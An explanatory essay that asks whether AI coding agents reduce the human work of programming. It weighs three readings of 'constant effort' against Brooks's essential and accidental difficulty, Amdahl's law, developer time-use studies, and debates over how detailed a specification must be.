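# Does AI Reduce the Work of Programming? Specification and Checking as the Human Cost of Coding Agents

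## What is said to stay constant when an AI agent writes the code?

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase (the files that make up a program), edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges a task done. Examples include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Such agents have made writing code much easier, but many developers hold that the human effort of programming stays roughly constant, because someone must still plan what the code should do and check that it does it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what they mean by "constant", which they use in at least three senses.

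### From request to release

Suppose a website has no way to recover a forgotten password, and somebody asks for one in a single line, "Let users reset their passwords." That line is a specification, which here means any statement of what a program must do, from a one-line request to a formal document. A developer turns it into a design in which the site emails the user a link containing a secret code, the link opens a form, and the database replaces the old password with the new one. Then the developer writes the code, along with tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

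The developer then submits all of this as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that needs approval before it joins the main codebase. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal and either asks for corrections or accepts it. The team then releases the new version to users, and someone has to maintain the feature for as long as it exists. freeCodeCamp's *Agentic AI Engineering in Practice* divides the same sequence into plan, design, build, test, deploy and maintain.

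In the argument about constant effort, the human time in this sequence is of two kinds. Planning effort is the time people spend deciding what they want and conveying it, including design decisions. Checking effort is the time they spend confirming that the code does what they wanted, by reading it, testing it or using other means. Execution comes between the two and consists of producing the code once people have settled what it should do. The division is a little artificial, because a developer often notices only while writing the code that nobody decided how long the emailed link should stay valid. Settling that question is planning, even though it happens during execution.

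### How an agent works through a task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent's software combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the whole text to a language model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs it, adds the output to the text and queries the model again. One request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which end when the model returns a final message and control goes back to the user.

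Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how an agent might fix a project's failing tests. The agent runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error output, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. Because it checks its work as it goes, it often fixes its own mistakes before anyone sees them.

By default, a coding agent stops when the model judges that the task is done, and that judgment can be mistaken. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an ordinary case in which a user asks for a "like" button, the agent edits the code and runs the tests, and the user then checks the result by hand and writes the next prompt. Users can hand over more of this work by writing down their manual checks for the agent to perform. They can also have a separate model send the agent back to work until it reaches a measurable goal, such as a score of 90 on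 a web-page quality test, or runs out of permitted attempts, though somebody still has to choose the goal.

Agents can now work through long tasks without help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task by how long a human expert would need for it. A model's time horizon is usually defined as the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the longest horizon on METR's software tasks at about five hours in January 2026 and about twelve hours for a model released soon afterwards, with a wide margin of error. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an account of METR's latest update, reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that would take a human about a work week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. The models did worse where success was a matter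 of judgment. METR asked them to design evaluations that its own staff could use, and the staff found none of them good enough.

Agents succeed less reliably on everyday work than the headline time horizon suggests. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. It also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign. People are assigning bigger jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who submit at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours has risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

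### The argument in premises

With the workflow and the agent in view, the case for constant effort runs as follows.

1. Code is right or wrong only relative to what someone wants it to do.
2. The agent cannot know everything that person wants, so a person must decide what is wanted and convey it.
3. The agent's output may be wrong even where the instructions were clear, so a person must check it.
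4. Neither the planning nor the checking shrinks when execution becomes cheap.

From these premises, proponents conclude that the human effort of programming stays about where it was.

An incident that Ken Alger recounts in *The Verification Bottleneck in AI-Generated Software* (2026) shows why the premises about intent and error appeal to working developers. Alger asked a coding agent for a password-reset feature and had one in about five minutes. It worked on every path a person would click through by hand. But the emailed link went on working after its first use, so anyone who later found the old email could have set a new password. The request had not mentioned that a link should work only once, because to Alger that went without saying. Tests written by the same agent would probably have missed the fault too, Alger argues, since they would have rested on the same understanding of the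 request. (The post goes on to recommend a commercial testing tool.)

The incident also shows that how much an agent can know without being told depends on the agent. Single-use reset links are ordinary security practice, and a better agent might well have added the rule unasked. But no agent can work out from general knowledge of websites whether this site's owner wants a password reset to log the user out on every other device, because well-designed websites differ on this.

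The premise about error is hard to dispute as it stands. Passing tests is some evidence that a program works, but a program can pass every test written for it and still do something nobody wanted. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, describes tests as only partial specifications and concludes that checking stays incomplete even in software, where a program's behavior is unusually easy to inspect.

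The argument depends mostly on the remaining premise, that planning and checking do not shrink. The other three establish at most that a person has some planning and some checking to do, not how much. Someone could accept all three and still believe that a developer will soon spend ten minutes on a feature that used to take a week.

### Three readings of "constant"

In the first reading (a), total human hours per task do not fall, because planning and checking take up all the time the agent saves in writing code.

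Reading (b) is the weaker claim that planning and checking take some minimum amount of human time. Total hours can fall, but not below that minimum, even if execution takes no human time.

Reading (c) is that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, so a feature twice as large takes twice as many human hours. Better agents may lower the hours per unit of size without changing this proportionality.

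The three are easier to tell apart with invented numbers. Suppose the password-reset feature takes ten hours by hand, with three hours of planning, four of writing and three of checking. An agent then takes over all the writing.

| Case | Planning | Writing | Checking | Total human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| With an agent, reading (a) | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| With an agent, reading (b) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
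| With an agent, reading (c), feature twice the size | 6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Under (b) the agent saves four hours of ten. A faster agent could not save more, because the writing already takes no time. Under (a) it saves nothing, because planning has grown by one hour and checking by three. Under (c) the work takes twelve hours instead of the original ten, but it produces twice as much software. If work by hand also scales with size, the larger feature would have taken twenty hours without the agent. An agent that halved the planning and checking would cut the twelve hours to six, and a feature four times the original size would then take twelve.

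The four premises support the floor in (b) but not (a). If planning and checking stay exactly as they were, total hours must fall by the time the writing used to take, which gives six hours rather than ten. Supporting (a) requires a further premise, that planning and checking grow by about as much as the writing shrank.

Specifying and checking might take more time when an agent writes the code. A developer who writes code by hand settles dozens of small questions without having to put the answers into words, but one who delegates has to state the answers beforehand or find out afterwards how the agent settled them. Checking can also become harder. Addy Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review* (2026), points out that a reviewer used to check the reasoning of a human author who already understood the change. With an agent's pull request, the reviewer may be the first person to work out why the code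 is as it is. These reasons don't establish how much time is added. The added hours are unlikely to equal the saved hours exactly, so (a) is best read as a rough claim that the net saving is small or nil.

Hours per task are also easy to confuse with elapsed time and with the length of the working week. Walger later gave an agent a written description of the required behavior and an independent test of it, and the agent got the reset link right after about twenty minutes, most of which needed nobody's attention. Only the attended minutes count as human effort. The working week may not get shorter, because people attempt more when code takes less effort to produce. Willison, in *Writing code is cheap now*, advises developers to send an agent a prompt whenever they instinctively feel that something is not worth the time to build. A developer who follows that advice may work as many hours as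 before and finish three times as many features. Effort per feature would then have dropped by two thirds, but the developer would feel just as busy.

### Who makes the claim

Practitioners make this argument in blog posts, company guides and conference talks, and most versions do not specify a reading. The most common image is a moving bottleneck. Osmani writes that the hard part of engineering has shifted from writing code to deciding whether to trust it, and freeCodeCamp's guide attributes a similar observation to Anthropic, that code review is the new constraint. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) uses the term "verification tax" and argues that individuals can code faster while verification, coordination and human judgment still limit the delivery of finished software. None of this implies (a), because a bottleneck can move to a later stage while the total work falls. Osmani also reports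 shipping things on an ordinary day that would not have been worth attempting a year earlier.

Willison comes closer to stating the floor: new code now takes almost no effort to produce, but good code still takes some, because it has to work, people have to know that it works, and it has to solve the right problem. Alger makes a similar point with hypothetical figures. If an agent writes a feature in five minutes and a person needs 45 minutes to test and review it, the process takes 50 minutes. Alger does not say how long the feature would have taken by hand, which we would need to know to tell (a) from (b).

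Clifford (2026), in *Agentics*, compares the effort of implementing code with the effort of verifying it and leans further towards (a), at least for careless teams. Agents have sharply reduced the effort of implementing code, while the effort of verifying it has fallen more slowly and in many cases has risen. Clifford, chief technology officer of a company that sells agent tools, also gives an example that points the other way. Elaborate automated tests for one project, of a kind that would once have been hard to justify, took only about two extra hours because an agent helped build them.

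Another version of the claim treats planning and checking as partial substitutes. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* argues that a developer who gives the agent a bare prompt becomes the test oracle, the person or thing that decides whether a program's output is right. Writing examples and executable tests beforehand takes more work at the start and less at the end, and the total is usually lowest somewhere between no specification and a full formal one. If that is correct, the three hours of planning and three hours of checking in the example are not each fixed. An extra hour of planning might remove two hours of checking, and the floor is the lowest total a team can reach.

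The clearest statement of (c) is in an academic paper, *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026), which says that "twice the task still means roughly twice the human effort" and builds a model to explain why.

### What would refute each reading

Reading (a) is the easiest to test. It is wrong if people using agents finish the same tasks, to the same standard, in clearly fewer human hours. An increase in lines of code or pull requests would not settle the question. The hours counted must include all work from the first request to the release, plus later repairs, because a team can always save checking time by releasing worse software.

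METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) illustrates the kind of measurement required. METR randomly assigned participants to a newer or an older model and asked them to make a program run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. But the study compared two AI models rather than an agent with unaided work. Progress was also easy to check, because it was measured by the program's running time. Comparisons with unaided developers on ordinary software bear on (a) more directly.

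Refuting (b) would require evidence that planning or checking hours fall well below their old level with no loss of quality, and keep falling as agents improve. The claim that some floor exists, however low, is harder to refute than the claim that the floor is the six hours in the example. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can displace human reviewers. Part of its evidence is that scores on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source projects, rose from about 2% for an early system to more than 70% by late 2025. SWE-bench grades an agent's answer by running the project's own tests, so these scores mostly reflect how well agents satisfy checks that people had already written.

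Osmani describes a more telling case, that of Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading the code. Chen runs 20 to 30 agents in parallel, writes them detailed plans, relies on an automated gate to check each change before it joins the codebase, and steps in when an agent gets stuck. If the software holds up, the sharp drop in hours spent checking each change is evidence against the claim that checking time can't fall below its old level. Chen has moved effort into planning, and says that the quality of a plan determines how long the agents can run unattended. Osmani adds that few teams share Chen's circumstances, with no colleagues who need to understand the code and no ten-year-old system underneath it.

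Reading (c) fails if human hours grow more slowly than the task. A feature eight times as large might need only twice the planning and checking, for example if one decision at the top settles hundreds below it. Liang mentions that possibility, along with automatic checks that take a person the same effort however long the program is, and agents that learn a user's wishes during a job. Testing (c) requires data across a wide range of task sizes and a measure of size that does not depend on how much help the agent needed. The obvious candidate is the hours an expert would take to do the task by hand. A single feature that took six hours instead of ten would refute (a) for that feature but would not refute (c).

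## How much of programming was writing code before agents?

The password-reset example assumed that writing code takes four hours of ten. The real share limits how much work agents can save by taking over the writing while planning and checking stay the same. They could cut the total by up to 90% if developers used to spend nine hours in ten writing code, but by at most 10% if developers spent only one. People were arguing about this share, and trying to measure it, long before coding agents existed.

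### Essential and accidental difficulty

The best-known argument that writing code was a small share of programming comes from Frederick Brooks, who had managed the design of IBM's OS/360 operating system. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) divides the difficulties of software into essential and accidental, in the sense of incidental. Essential difficulty lies in deciding on the data, rules and functions that have to fit together whatever programming language the team uses. Accidental difficulty lies in expressing those decisions so that a machine can run them. In the password-reset feature, deciding that a link should work only once is essential work, and looking up the command that deletes a row from this particular database is accidental.

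Brooks considered it essential work to test whether the design is right, and accidental work to test whether the code faithfully represents it. An hour that a developer records as "testing" or "debugging" may include both kinds.

Brooks pointed out that an invention that reduced all the accidental work to zero would raise productivity tenfold only if that work had taken more than nine tenths of the effort. He doubted that it took that much, and predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. Unlike the nine-tenths condition, which is arithmetic, his doubt was a judgment, and he introduced the claim that conceptual work takes most of the time with the words "as I believe".

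### From a schedule rule to a limit of 1.2

Brooks had put numbers on the stages of a project a decade earlier. *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book of essays on managing software projects, gives a rule of thumb for scheduling:

- one third for planning
- one sixth for coding
- one quarter for testing components and early versions of the system
- one quarter for testing the system with all its components in place

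Few of the conventionally scheduled projects Brooks examined allotted half their time to testing, but most spent half on it. Brooks's scheduling rule divides calendar time rather than hours of effort, and its "testing" includes fixing any problems found.

Amdahl's law shows what faster coding could do for such a project. The computer architect Gene Amdahl devised the argument for machines that run parts of a program in parallel, but it applies to any job with several steps. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let a tool make a fraction *p* of it *s* times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*, so

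overall gain = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows without limit, *p*/*s* shrinks to zero and the gain approaches 1/(1 − *p*). For coding, *p* is one sixth, so the limit is 1/(1 − 1/6) = 1.2, and a project that took 60 days would take 50. Most of this gain comes from the first fivefold speedup in coding, which gives 1.15. Brooks's nine-tenths condition follows from the same formula, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

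The total falls by a sixth if planning and testing stay the same, as reading (b) assumes. But if the other five sixths of the work grew by only a fifth, that would cancel the saving, and the project would take 60 days again. The smaller the original share of coding, the less extra planning and checking it takes to make reading (a) true.

### How developers spent their days

Brooks based his schedule rule on experience with large projects of an earlier era. Researchers have since asked developers how they spend their time, watched them work and logged their computer activity.

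The largest of these studies, *Today was a Good Day* by Meyer, Barr and colleagues, collected 5,971 responses from professional developers at Microsoft, with estimates of how they had divided their day. *The Daily Life of Software Engineers during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Russo, Hanel and colleagues (2021), reprints the shares for a typical day: 17% coding, 14% fixing bugs, 8% testing, 5% code review, 3% specification, 15% meetings and 10% email. Tom Zimmermann, who co-wrote the Microsoft study, told the Microsoft Research Podcast (2019) that developers wrote code for 96 minutes on a good day and 66 on a bad one. Microsoft does not seem unusual. When Russo and colleagues asked 192 engineers about the same categories in spring 2020, coding took 18% of their time in one round and 20% in the next. These engineers were working from home, mostly for other companies.

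A later Microsoft survey, reported in *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025), found a lower figure for coding. It asked 484 developers in June and July 2024 about their previous five workdays. Coding took about 11% of their time, slightly less than communication and meetings at 12%. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. Respondents wanted to spend about 20% of their time coding. Only 8% of the people invited completed the survey, and a security push at the time may have made the week atypical.

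Logs and direct observation give somewhat higher figures. For *The Work Life of Developers*, Meyer, Barton and colleagues monitored the computers of 20 professional developers at four companies for an average of 11 workdays each. Coding took 21.0% of the time, email 14.5% and work-related web browsing 11.4%. For the earlier *Software Developers' Perceptions of Productivity* (2014), Meyer, Fritz and colleagues observed developers directly. The developers spent 32.3% of their time coding and 3.9% debugging, according to a 2015 summary by *It Will Never Work in Theory*.

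Other studies have measured how developers divide the time they spend on code. In *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, Minelli, Mocci and Lanza recorded about 200 hours of work in a code editor by 18 developers, eleven of them students. The developers spent about 70% of that time understanding the program and about 5% editing. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) cites a field study of 78 professionals at two Chinese IT companies, who spent about 58% of their time on understanding. *Empirical Study of Phased Model of Software Change* (2019) reports a median of 50% over 34 code changes, with wide variation between changes.

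### Why the shares differ

Much of the spread in the figures for coding comes from what each study counted.

| Study | Share | What counted as coding |
|---|---|---|
| Logged editor sessions | 5% | Changing the text of the program |
| Microsoft survey, 2024 | 11% | Writing new features; tests, debugging and restructuring old code were separate |
| Microsoft workday survey | 17% | Coding as respondents understood it; bug fixing and testing were separate |
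| Monitored computers, four companies | 21% | Reading, editing and moving around in code |
| JetBrains survey, 2025 | over 60% | Coding plus neighboring work such as debugging and restructuring |

The last figure comes from the software company JetBrains, and *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites it alongside the 11–16% from surveys with finer categories. The shares also have different denominators. The 5% is a share of time in an editing session, after the researchers removed idle periods longer than five minutes, while the 11% is a share of a working week with many meetings.

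The high figures for understanding code depend just as much on definitions. Minelli and colleagues counted every pause of more than a second between bursts of typing or mouse movement as understanding, but a developer who stops for ten seconds to think about the next line is arguably writing code, or planning it. In addition, more than half of the recorded sessions came from one person.

Self-reports are also unreliable because people misjudge their own time. Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019), in *Developer Testing in The IDE*, monitored thousands of developers in four programming environments. The developers spent about a quarter of their time on tests but believed they spent half, according to the summary in *Profiling Software Developers with Process Mining and N-Gram Language Models* (2021). Logs are incomplete too. Meyer, Barton and colleagues could not classify the 12% of time that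 their developers spent controlling other computers remotely, some of which was probably coding.

Recent estimates have not settled the question. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, an essay updated in October 2026, cites data from the company Software.com, which monitored 250,000 developers and found a median of 52 minutes of coding a day. It also cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that puts writing and testing code at 25–35% of the development process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a commentary on a study of AI coding tools by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, applies Amdahl's law to increases in code changes and software releases. It infers that the tools speed up about 35% of the work, which would cap the overall speedup at 1.53 times. The 35% figure is calculated from output rather than from timing developers' work.

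### Why typing time does not cap the gain

The small share of the workday spent coding would limit the gain from agents only if they did nothing except what the surveys call coding. The *93% of Developers* essay says, "The tools are fighting over 11% of the workday." By Amdahl's law, removing that 11% would speed up the work by a factor of only 1.12. The essay later warns, however, that a universal ceiling of 10% goes further than the evidence supports.

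Agents do more than write code. A developer who adds a password reset by hand has to find where the website handles its users, read those files, write the change, run it, see it crash and work out why. A survey would divide these steps among several categories, but an agent can do all of them. The shares from the large Microsoft survey, in the table below, show how much difference this makes. Development time in the table means coding, bug fixing, testing, review, specification and documentation, which together made up 48% of the typical day.

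| Work the agent takes over | Share of the day | Largest gain over the whole day | Largest gain in development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Coding and bug fixing | 31% | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Coding, bug fixing and testing | 39% | 1.6 | 5.3 |

In each row, the right figure for human hours per feature probably lies between the two gains. Meetings to plan the feature belong in its total, but other meetings would take place whatever the team was building.

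As a forecast, the bottom row overstates how much work agents could remove. Part of testing and bug fixing is checking whether the program does what somebody wanted, and a person may still have to do that. The survey's bug fixing category also combines execution, such as correcting a misspelled variable name, with work closer to planning, such as discovering in the debugger that two features have contradictory rules. The survey categories therefore don't show how much of that 14% an agent could remove.

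Developers read code partly to find where to make a change, and an agent that makes the change can do that search too. But someone who has to decide whether the change is acceptable may still need to understand the code around it. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) notes that AI assistants may perform some of the reasoning that programmers used to do. Its main result is that people working on existing code with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, got faster without understanding the code better. Some of the reading they skipped before the edit may have to happen later, when somebody reviews or repairs the change.

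Having an agent write the code can also save less time than coding's share of the workday suggests. Some of the time counted as coding is spent planning, because people notice many of the gaps in their ideas only during implementation, as Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month*.

### Did Brooks's prediction hold for earlier tools?

Programming tools had brought large gains before 1986. According to Brooks, most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold improvement in productivity. These languages let programmers write in something closer to ordinary notation, which a compiler translates into machine instructions. If the rest of the work stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that a fivefold gain was possible only if at least four fifths of the effort had gone into what the new languages removed. Expressing the program must therefore once have been most of the job,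 at least for people writing machine-level code.

Time-sharing, which gave programmers results within moments instead of making them wait for a batch of jobs to run, brought a smaller gain. Unix and Interlisp, programming environments with integrated libraries and common file formats, seemed to have improved productivity by whole-number factors. None of these brought a tenfold gain by itself. Brooks accepted that many improvements combined could do so, but he predicted that no single one would, reasoning that each success leaves less accidental work for the next tool to remove.

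Those gains are observers' estimates, not measurements. In the later time-use studies, coding takes less than half of the workday, which fits Brooks's account. The studies can't confirm it, though, because none of them separates essential from accidental work.

Reusing existing software is harder to reconcile with the idea of a fixed human minimum. A team that adopts an existing component skips much of its design and testing as well as the coding. Brooks listed buying software among the promising attacks on the essence of the problem, since *n* copies of a system in use multiply its developers' productivity by *n*. The first team to build something may have to do the essential work, but the next team can often reuse the result. *The Specification Is the Work*, an essay that applies Brooks's distinction to AI, argues similarly that an agent can produce a to-do list app from a very short request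 because everybody already knows what such an app does.

Brooks was most skeptical of "automatic programming", which meant generating a program from a statement of the problem. Following the computer scientist David Parnas, Brooks argued that people usually have to specify the method of solution as well. The exceptions, such as sorting and some differential equations, involved few parameters, many known methods and explicit rules for choosing among them. Brooks found it hard to imagine how the technique could extend to ordinary software. Coding agents have now extended it, and an agent given the line "Let users reset their passwords" can choose a method and implement it.

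Agents can also reduce some of the essential work. Brooks recommended building quick prototypes because clients cannot say exactly what they want until they have tried a few versions, and each version takes much less work to build with an agent. Someone still has to try the versions and choose between them, and Brooks thought the hardest single part of making software was deciding precisely what to build.

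## Why does a short request not replace a specification?

People still have to decide what to build when an agent writes the code, but they can state their decisions briefly or at length. An agent can build something that works from "Let users reset their passwords", but many different programs fit that request, and the person who wrote it would reject some of them.

### A specification as a set of programs

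Every specification has a set of programs that satisfy it. Each added detail removes programs from that set, unless the text already implied it. MIT's course notes *6.005 — Software Construction* compare the strength of specifications by the size of this set, where a strong specification has few legal implementations.

Hillel Wayne, in *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, gives the example of a businessperson who wants a tool to convert miles to kilometers. A command-line script, a mobile app and a large corporate web service would all satisfy that request. Adding that it should be a text box on a website excludes most possible programs, but still allows a program to multiply by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. Wayne calls a specification sufficient if the person would be satisfied with any reasonable program that fits it, so somebody who doesn't care about the second decimal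 place doesn't need to mention it.

Let *S* be the set of programs that the text allows and *W* the set that the person would accept. The text is sufficient if every program in *S* is also in *W*. Code is the extreme case because it picks out a single program, and few people need to be that precise. Extra detail also doesn't guarantee that the text is sufficient. O'Reilly's guide warns that people can be precise about the wrong thing, in which case *S* is small but lies outside *W*.

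### What one line leaves open

The one-line request for a password reset leaves at least these decisions to the agent.

| Decision | Usual convention | Can the agent fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the emailed link work? | A short period, often an hour or so | Roughly; a company policy may set the exact figure |
| Can someone use the link twice? | No | Yes |
| What does the site show if no account has that address? | The same message as for a known address, so that strangers cannot find out who has an account | Usually, though some owners would rather tell customers about a typing error |
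| How many resets can one person request? | Some limit per hour | It can add a limit, but the right number depends on the site |
| Does a reset log the user out on other devices? | Sites differ | No |

If ten such decisions had two possible answers each, the request would allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of the feature. A developer does not have to make all ten decisions, because an agent can settle some by convention and others from the existing code, which will show, for instance, how the site already sends email. A short request can therefore work without being sufficient in Wayne's sense. It still allows bad programs, but a capable agent is unlikely to choose them.

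How well a short request works depends on the shared prior, meaning what the agent can correctly assume about a person's wishes without instruction. The prior must be very accurate to cover many decisions at once. If an agent guesses each of twenty open decisions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all twenty right in only about 36% of attempts. The developer could prevent the failures by specifying only the decisions the agent would get wrong, but would have to know beforehand which ones they are. Alger left out the rule about single-use links because it seemed too obvious to mention.

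### Does a precise specification turn into code?

Gabriella Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) argues against the hope that engineers can become managers who write specifications and leave the rest to agents. The argument has four steps.

1. Handing over work through a specification pays only if specifying the work takes less effort than doing it.
2. An agent produces a working program reliably only if the document is precise enough.
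3. A document that precise becomes code, or English so structured that it strongly resembles code.
4. The labor of programming therefore changes its form but still demands the same precision.

Gonzalez also doubts that specifications make people think harder. Writing a good one is difficult and uncomfortable, and an engineer under pressure to deliver quickly will skip the difficult part. Gonzalez concludes that anyone who mainly wants to save time is probably better off writing the code directly.

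The third step relies on an essay the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in the late 1970s, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. People had proposed machines that would take instructions in ordinary language, expecting that if the machine did more of the work, the human would do less. Dijkstra replied that an interface does more than divide a fixed amount of labor, because communicating across it is also work, so changing the interface can leave both sides with more to do.

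Dijkstra thought formal notation made the human's part of the work easier. A formal text has to obey only a few simple rules, which exclude many kinds of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary speech. He thought our native tongue feels natural largely because we can easily talk nonsense in it without noticing. With algebraic symbols, schoolchildren can solve problems that once required genius.

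Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmable in English or Dutch would be extremely difficult to make, but that suspicion is now out of date. Syme (2025), in *On Natural Language Programming*, holds that well-written natural language is now enough to guide computers through useful tasks repeatedly. Dijkstra's point about interfaces doesn't depend on that prediction. *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding* divides the work of communicating into stating the intent, interpreting it, verifying that it was understood and resolving ambiguities. Agents now do the interpreting, while people still do much of the rest. Dijkstra showed that this remaining work can outweigh the saving, but he didn't show that it does.

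Gonzalez's second step is easier to dispute. To get a working program, the document only has to rule out the programs that the agent might plausibly write but the person would reject. The amount of text this takes varies a lot from program to program.

### One sixth of the length

Gonzalez's main example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that monitors a task board and keeps a coding agent running on every open task. OpenAI published it as a specification, with a sample implementation in the programming language Elixir, and invited people to have their own agents build it in any language.

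Gonzalez points out that much of the document reads like a program. It lists the fields of each record with their data types. It gives a formula for the delay after a failure, which starts at ten seconds and doubles with each further failure, up to five minutes. The startup routine appears as pseudocode, an informal notation that imitates a programming language. One section repeats earlier material so that an agent can implement it quickly.

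Even so, Gonzalez says Symphony's specification is one sixth as long as its Elixir code. A commenter in the Lobsters discussion of Gonzalez's post counted 3,388 lines of text in the project and 16,063 lines of Elixir, which is closer to a fifth. If a line of each took equally long to write, a working specification of that size would take about four fifths less time to write than the code. The saving would disappear only if each line of specification took five or six times as long as a line of code. On length alone, Symphony is evidence against Gonzalez's claim that specifying is no simpler than coding.

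According to Gonzalez, the specification didn't work. Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in Haskell, and the result had several bugs. After Gonzalez prompted Claude Code to fix them, the program still made no progress on a sample task, to create a blank repository (a folder with version tracking).

That was one attempt with one agent in a less common language. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) report in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* that OpenAI's own agent built the Elixir version in one go and later succeeded in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python. They had a stake in the result and don't say what counted as success. A success rate over many attempts, judged by a fixed set of tests, would be better evidence than either account.

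The specification also took more work than its length suggests. According to *Building Symphony*, a post by the engineer who created the system, it came out of the working implementation. The engineer extracted the implementation's ideas into text, had Codex build the program in several languages, and fixed the gaps that each build exposed. The team had learned from earlier versions, for example, that an agent can get stuck in its own history, so the specification limits how many turns an agent takes before a fresh start. The post also gives the core idea in one line, an orchestrator that guarantees a running agent for every open task. The engineer found that line useful but not enough to produce usable software. Somebody starting from it would have had to make the same discoveries, in prose or in code.

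Gonzalez also gives the example of YAML, a format for configuration files. Its specification is extremely detailed and comes with tests, yet most programs that read YAML do not fully conform to it, so a detailed specification doesn't guarantee an exact implementation. People still use those programs every day, which suggests that many users don't need exact conformity.

### A library with no code

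An experiment by Drew Breunig produced the opposite ratio. *All You Need is Specs?* (Breunig, 2026) describes whenwords, a software library released without any code. Its five functions convert between computer timestamps and phrases such as "3 hours ago". Breunig published a specification of about 500 lines, 125 tests that pair an input with the required output, and a short prompt for the user to give to an agent. Claude implemented the library on the first attempt in every language Breunig tried, including Ruby, Rust and Swift.

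In *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written*, Dahl describes asking Claude for a Python version. The code was 250 lines long, the specification 500, and the tests another 500. Dahl proposes, half seriously, that as a project matures, its specification always ends up longer than its code.

Symphony is a counterexample so far. A plausible reason for the difference is that Whenwords consists almost entirely of small choices about wording and rounding, each of which takes about as many words to explain as to program. Other software is easy to describe but hard to build. A commenter in the Lobsters discussion mentions the official JavaScript specification, which leaves out how to reclaim unused memory and describes some data structures as simple lists, although a fast engine needs something more elaborate. The specification is therefore simpler than a production engine, but nobody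 could derive such an engine from it alone.

A specification can also be worth writing because it can be reused. Breunig had whenwords built in seven programming languages. If each version was about as long as Dahl's, the seven would total 1,750 lines, compared with 1,000 for the specification and tests. Breunig would still want a shared codebase when speed, security updates or support matter, partly because a customer's bug is very hard to reproduce when every customer has different generated code.

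Even this small specification contained mistakes. In *Learnings from a No-Code Library* (2026), Breunig reports that users found tests that contradicted the written rounding rule. Larger projects in the same style involved long discussions about the right way to implement something, despite good specifications and large test collections. Breunig used to think of the method as an equation in which a specification and tests produce code, but now describes it as a loop in which writing the code improves the specification.

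### What documents leave out

Peter Naur, another computer scientist, would have expected these gaps. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he calls their theory of the program. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify its design, and see how best to change the program when the world changes. Naur thinks documents are secondary and can never contain the whole theory. Part of the theory is the ability to recognize that a new demand resembles something the program already handles, and he holds that nobody can reduce this ability to rules.

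His main evidence comes from a compiler that one group wrote and a second group set out to extend for a slightly larger programming language. The second group had the full program text, extensive design documents and access to the first group. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that ignored facilities the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but additions had made it useless.

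If Naur is right, a written specification can be enough to build a program but not enough to maintain it. The successful builds of whenwords and Symphony show only that agents could produce the first version, so they don't test this. Someone who specifies a feature but never reads the code may end up like the second group, able to request changes but unable to tell a natural extension from a damaging patch.

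Naur concluded that reviving a program from its documents alone is "strictly impossible", a stronger claim than two cases from industry can support. He also argued that a programmer's judgment can't be reduced to explicit rules, but a language model doesn't work from a list of written rules. We don't yet know whether an agent can rebuild enough of the theory from code and records. Naur recommended that a new team discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh, which takes far less labor when an agent writes the replacement.

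### What the agent can assume

In *On the success of 'natural language programming'*, Brooker (2025) answers Dijkstra by pointing out that people have always specified nearly all programs in natural language. Customers describe what they want in vague terms. Developers fill the gaps with common sense and experience of similar projects, and ask about the rest, such as whether a "daily average" means the mean or the median. Once a team has agreed on what such a term means, later requests can rely on it. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, sees agents as new participants in this conversation.

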